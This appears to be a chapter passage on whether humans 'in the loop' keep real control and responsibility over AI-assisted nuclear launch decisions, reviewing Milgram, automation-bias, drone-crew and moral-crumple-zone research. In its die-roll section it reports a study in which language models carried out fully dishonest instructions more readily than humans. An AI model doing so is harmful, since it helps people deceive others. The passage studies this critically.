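A person can be in the loop without much of the control and knowledge that blame requires. A duty officer has very little of either if he must press a key within 20 seconds, sees only the computer's conclusion and faces a court martial for refusing. His involvement might still count as human control under every promise in the table. RSIS observes that states have not yet worked out how to define human control or what qualifies as oversight.

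Time is the most obvious constraint. The U.S. Department of Defense claimed in 2022 that the President would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, because sensors should detect and identify an attack with high confidence and procedures leave room for deliberation. It added that American forces can withstand a first attack, so they do not depend on launching before it lands. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden’s Nuclear Posture Review* welcomes this, but objects that the posture as a whole could still leave a president with ten minutes to decide. The President would take part in the decision in either case, and both accounts of the time available may be right, since the Department was describing likely crises and the critique the worst one.

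AI might give a president more time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Hays). If the assessment takes two minutes less, the president has two more minutes to decide. But the president would then depend more on an assessment that nobody has had time to check, and planners might use the saved minutes for something else.

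Whether people in such a position would use the control they have is partly an empirical matter. Psychologists and economists have studied whether distance from the victim, the chance to pass an unpleasant task to a machine, and trust in a machine's reports could make people less likely to use it.

### Shocks at a distance

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping to study learning. Each time a "learner" made a mistake, the volunteer was told to give him a stronger electric shock, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram compared many versions of this procedure. The versions described below used about 40 men each.

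| Arrangement | Went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, audible only when he pounds on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in another room, protesting aloud | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer must hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | About 20% |
| An accomplice gives the shocks while the volunteer does a minor task | 92.5% |

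Obedience fell by more than half between the first arrangement and the fourth. With 40 men in each group, so large a drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Letting the volunteer see the victim reduced obedience much more than letting him hear the victim, and a missile crew can neither see nor hear its victims. In the last row, 37 of 40 men carried on when somebody else pressed the switch, which is close to what Anders feared from the division of labour. But no machine made a decision in any of these experiments, so they are evidence about moral distance in general, not about computers specifically.

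Distance from the authority, by contrast, reduced obedience. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, most men stopped early, and some gave weaker shocks than they claimed. Launch crews also receive their orders from far away. Going by Milgram's figures, this should make it easier for them to refuse, though months of drill may push them to obey, just as an experimenter in the room would.

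After the shocks were over, Milgram asked many of the men how much responsibility they, the experimenter and the learner each bore. Those who had refused to go on gave themselves about 48 per cent, the experimenter 39 and the learner 13. Those who had obeyed to the end gave themselves about 36 per cent, the experimenter 38 and the learner 25. The obedient men accepted less responsibility, but they shifted it to the learner, not to the experimenter giving the orders. Because Milgram asked only afterwards, these answers may be excuses for what the men did rather than causes of it.

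Later researchers have questioned how far to trust the results. Only a little over half of the participants told Milgram that they had fully believed the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan, Wanner and colleagues (2020) returned to an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and found that the men who believed in the learner's pain were more likely to disobey. This particularly affects the distance results, because it is easier to doubt the suffering of a man behind a wall than of a man whose hand the participant is holding down. Some of what looks like moral distance may therefore have been disbelief.

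Nobody can ethically repeat Milgram's full series of experiments. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) used about 40 participants per group and stopped them at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to leave. Seventy per cent were ready to continue, against 82.5 per cent in Milgram's comparable version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This supports the basic finding about obedience, but Burger did not test the effect of distance. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants. They found that 43.6 per cent obeyed fully and that closeness to the learner was among the factors associated with refusing. This confirms the pattern in Milgram's data but can't remove the problem of disbelief, because the data are the same.

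### Asking a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and were paid more for reporting a higher number, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the results themselves, while others had a machine report for them and could instruct it in one of three ways.

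When participants reported their die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine, such as what to report after rolling a one, about three-quarters were honest. When they chose the examples from which the machine would learn, about half were. When they only set a dial between accuracy and profit, between 12 and 16 per cent chose full honesty.

All three groups used a machine, so using one cannot by itself explain the difference between them. People cheated most when they could get the result they wanted without spelling out the lie. If the same is true of nuclear decisions, a vague instruction would be more worrying than a fixed trigger. Someone who approves the rule "if five bombs explode here, destroy these cities" has had to read what it will do. A president who told a planning system to restore deterrence at acceptable cost would be more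 like the participants who used the dial.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. People did not consistently ask for more cheating when the agent was a machine, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. So a human subordinate may refuse an instruction even when the person giving it feels no worse than he would giving it to a machine.

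In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people decide jointly with either another person or a computer how to divide money with someone who had no say. Sharing the decision with a computer instead of a person had no measurable effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what they chose. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine relieves people of responsibility more than a human partner would, though only money was at stake.

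The die-roll studies measured petty dishonesty for a small personal gain. A leader who sets up a retaliation has nothing similar to gain, and the retaliation would kill people rather than take money from a research budget. The finding about vague instructions might still apply, since it does not obviously depend on money, but nobody has tested it with lives at stake or with people who hold office.

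### Believing the screen

Automation bias may lead even a conscientious officer who dreads starting a war to believe a wrong report because a computer produced it. This is a different failure from wanting to avoid blame.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid, which they knew was imperfect, as well as gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users noticed it 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same problems 97 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, its users took that action about 65 per cent of the time.

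Suppose that an officer who examines the evidence independently would catch nine false alarms in ten. If he accepts the computer's verdict without examining the evidence in 65 per cent of cases, he will catch only about three in ten. Although he is in the loop every time, he is a much weaker safeguard than his formal role suggests. These numbers are only an illustration, because students in a simulation may not behave like warning officers.

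A year later the same researchers found that people made fewer of these errors when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Responsibility can therefore make people check more carefully, as well as result from their having control. An officer who expects to answer for his judgement may look at the gauges if he has them and has time to look.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and the effect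 levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for officials, the leaders most likely to rely too readily on AI would be those who have been briefed on it but have little experience of how it fails. Confidence, the difficulty of the task and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected the answers.

Other researchers have looked for this bias without finding it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked 605 people in the Netherlands to decide on teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Two further experiments, with 904 people and with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result. Perhaps people are more sceptical of computers when making personnel decisions than when monitoring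 gauges. The comparisons also differed, because all the Dutch participants received advice, while half of Skitka and colleagues' students received none. People may defer to advice whether it comes from a person or a computer.

The warning officers of 1979 and 1980 doubted their computers, as did Petrov, but they had good reasons to. A Patriot missile crew in the Iraq war of 2003 faced a harder decision. On 23 March their system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and they shot it down, killing both men aboard. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Automation bias is a plausible part of the explanation, but with so little time and no other source of information, a crew with no special trust in computers might have done the same.

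### The moral buffer and the drone crews

Mary Cummings, a human-factors engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, considered distance and automation together in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004). She described a moral buffer as a layer of technology between a person and the harm he does, which lets him feel less accountable for it. It can hide the victims, as in Milgram's first arrangement, or make the computer seem to make the decision, so that the operator feels he has only carried out its recommendation. Her examples included a planning tool for missile strikes that looked like an office spreadsheet and had a cartoon dog that offered help.

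Cummings was writing about design, and on her account a military command could make a moral buffer thinner or thicker without removing the human. One screen might show a numbered option and a box to tick, while another might show how many people were expected to die in each city. Both would satisfy the promise of a human in the loop. Fisher's proposal to put the code beside a volunteer's heart was an attempt to remove the buffer altogether. But Cummings based her argument on Milgram and on research about automation, and she did not measure whether users of the spreadsheet felt less accountable than users of a grimmer display.

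Drone crews seem at first to be evidence against her view. They kill from thousands of miles away, with a lot of help from computers and no danger to themselves. If distance and screens removed the feeling of responsibility, we would expect these crews to be untroubled.

Chappelle, Goodman, Reardon and colleagues (2014) surveyed nearly 1,100 operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*. They found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with the 10 to 18 per cent that other researchers had found in troops returning from deployment. Otto and Webber (2013) used medical records to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The two groups had similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for age, deployments and earlier diagnoses.

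These figures are hard to square with a simple theory that physical distance numbs people. They fit better with a theory that people's reactions depend on what they can see. A bomber pilot is gone within seconds, while a drone crew may watch a man for days, see him with his family, and keep watching the site after the missile hits, so the camera offsets much of the distance. A missile officer would have only a message and a key, with no picture of the target, which makes him closer than a drone pilot to Milgram's volunteer behind the wall.

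Distress is also only an indirect measure of felt responsibility. Drone crews work long, irregular shifts and go home to their families in between, which could exhaust even those who never fired at anyone. Diagnoses may understate distress, since a pilot who reports it can lose his flying status. Someone might also feel fully responsible for a killing he believes was right without developing any symptoms.

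### From the laboratory to a launch order

No experiment can reproduce a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Volunteers know at some level that a university will not let them kill anyone, and players in a simulation know that they will go home afterwards. Long, realistic games come closest. Participants in RAND's games described a crushing sense of responsibility, but they were risking only their reputations.

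We don't know whether people would check a machine's output more or less carefully in a nuclear crisis than they do in studies. They may check much more carefully when an error would end their country, or less carefully because frightened people under a deadline tend to fall back on what they have practised. Launch crews have practised turning keys, but presidents have seldom practised at all, so neither the trained operators in some studies nor the members of the public in others are a good stand-in for them.

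In several experiments, ordinary people failed to notice an error and act on it under fairly mild conditions. Officials who say that a human in the loop will prevent a mistaken launch assume that the person would notice the error and stop it. The experiments are enough to reject that assumption as a general rule, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real officer would fail. They are also too indirect to support the claim that anyone who works through a machine will stop feeling responsible.

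### Who takes the blame

A person may lose control of a decision and still get all the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation that built it.

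One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. Early accounts blamed human error, though the operators had acted on a misleading display. Elish claims that the blame operators receive in such cases is out of proportion to the control they had, though she does not claim that they are always innocent.

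In a more mixed example, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her several seconds before the crash but did not classify her correctly in time to brake. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, was looking at her phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. She seems to deserve some blame, but the company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and had given one person the job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, a task people are known to do badly.

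Blaming a person unfairly is the reverse of the responsibility gap, in which nobody can be held responsible. An institution might even avoid the gap by creating this problem, since a person in the loop is somebody to hold responsible. Hays quotes General Cotton assuring senators that AI would remain subordinate to the "authority and accountability vested in humans", but the same people may not have both. A junior officer who confirms a computer's assessment in 30 seconds might be accountable, while the engineers and commanders who designed the procedure keep the authority. Even Petrov, who judged correctly, said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

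Nuclear command also differs from the car and the power plant because the person at the centre of it is a president, not a junior operator. A president has years in which to order the missiles off alert, refuse to plan for launch under attack, or demand a warning display that shows how uncertain the evidence is. If he does none of these things and then launches by mistake, he might truthfully say that the computer had shown an attack as certain and that he had only seven minutes, but the lack of time would be partly his own doing. The officer who confirmed the warning could not have made these changes and would deserve much less of the blame.
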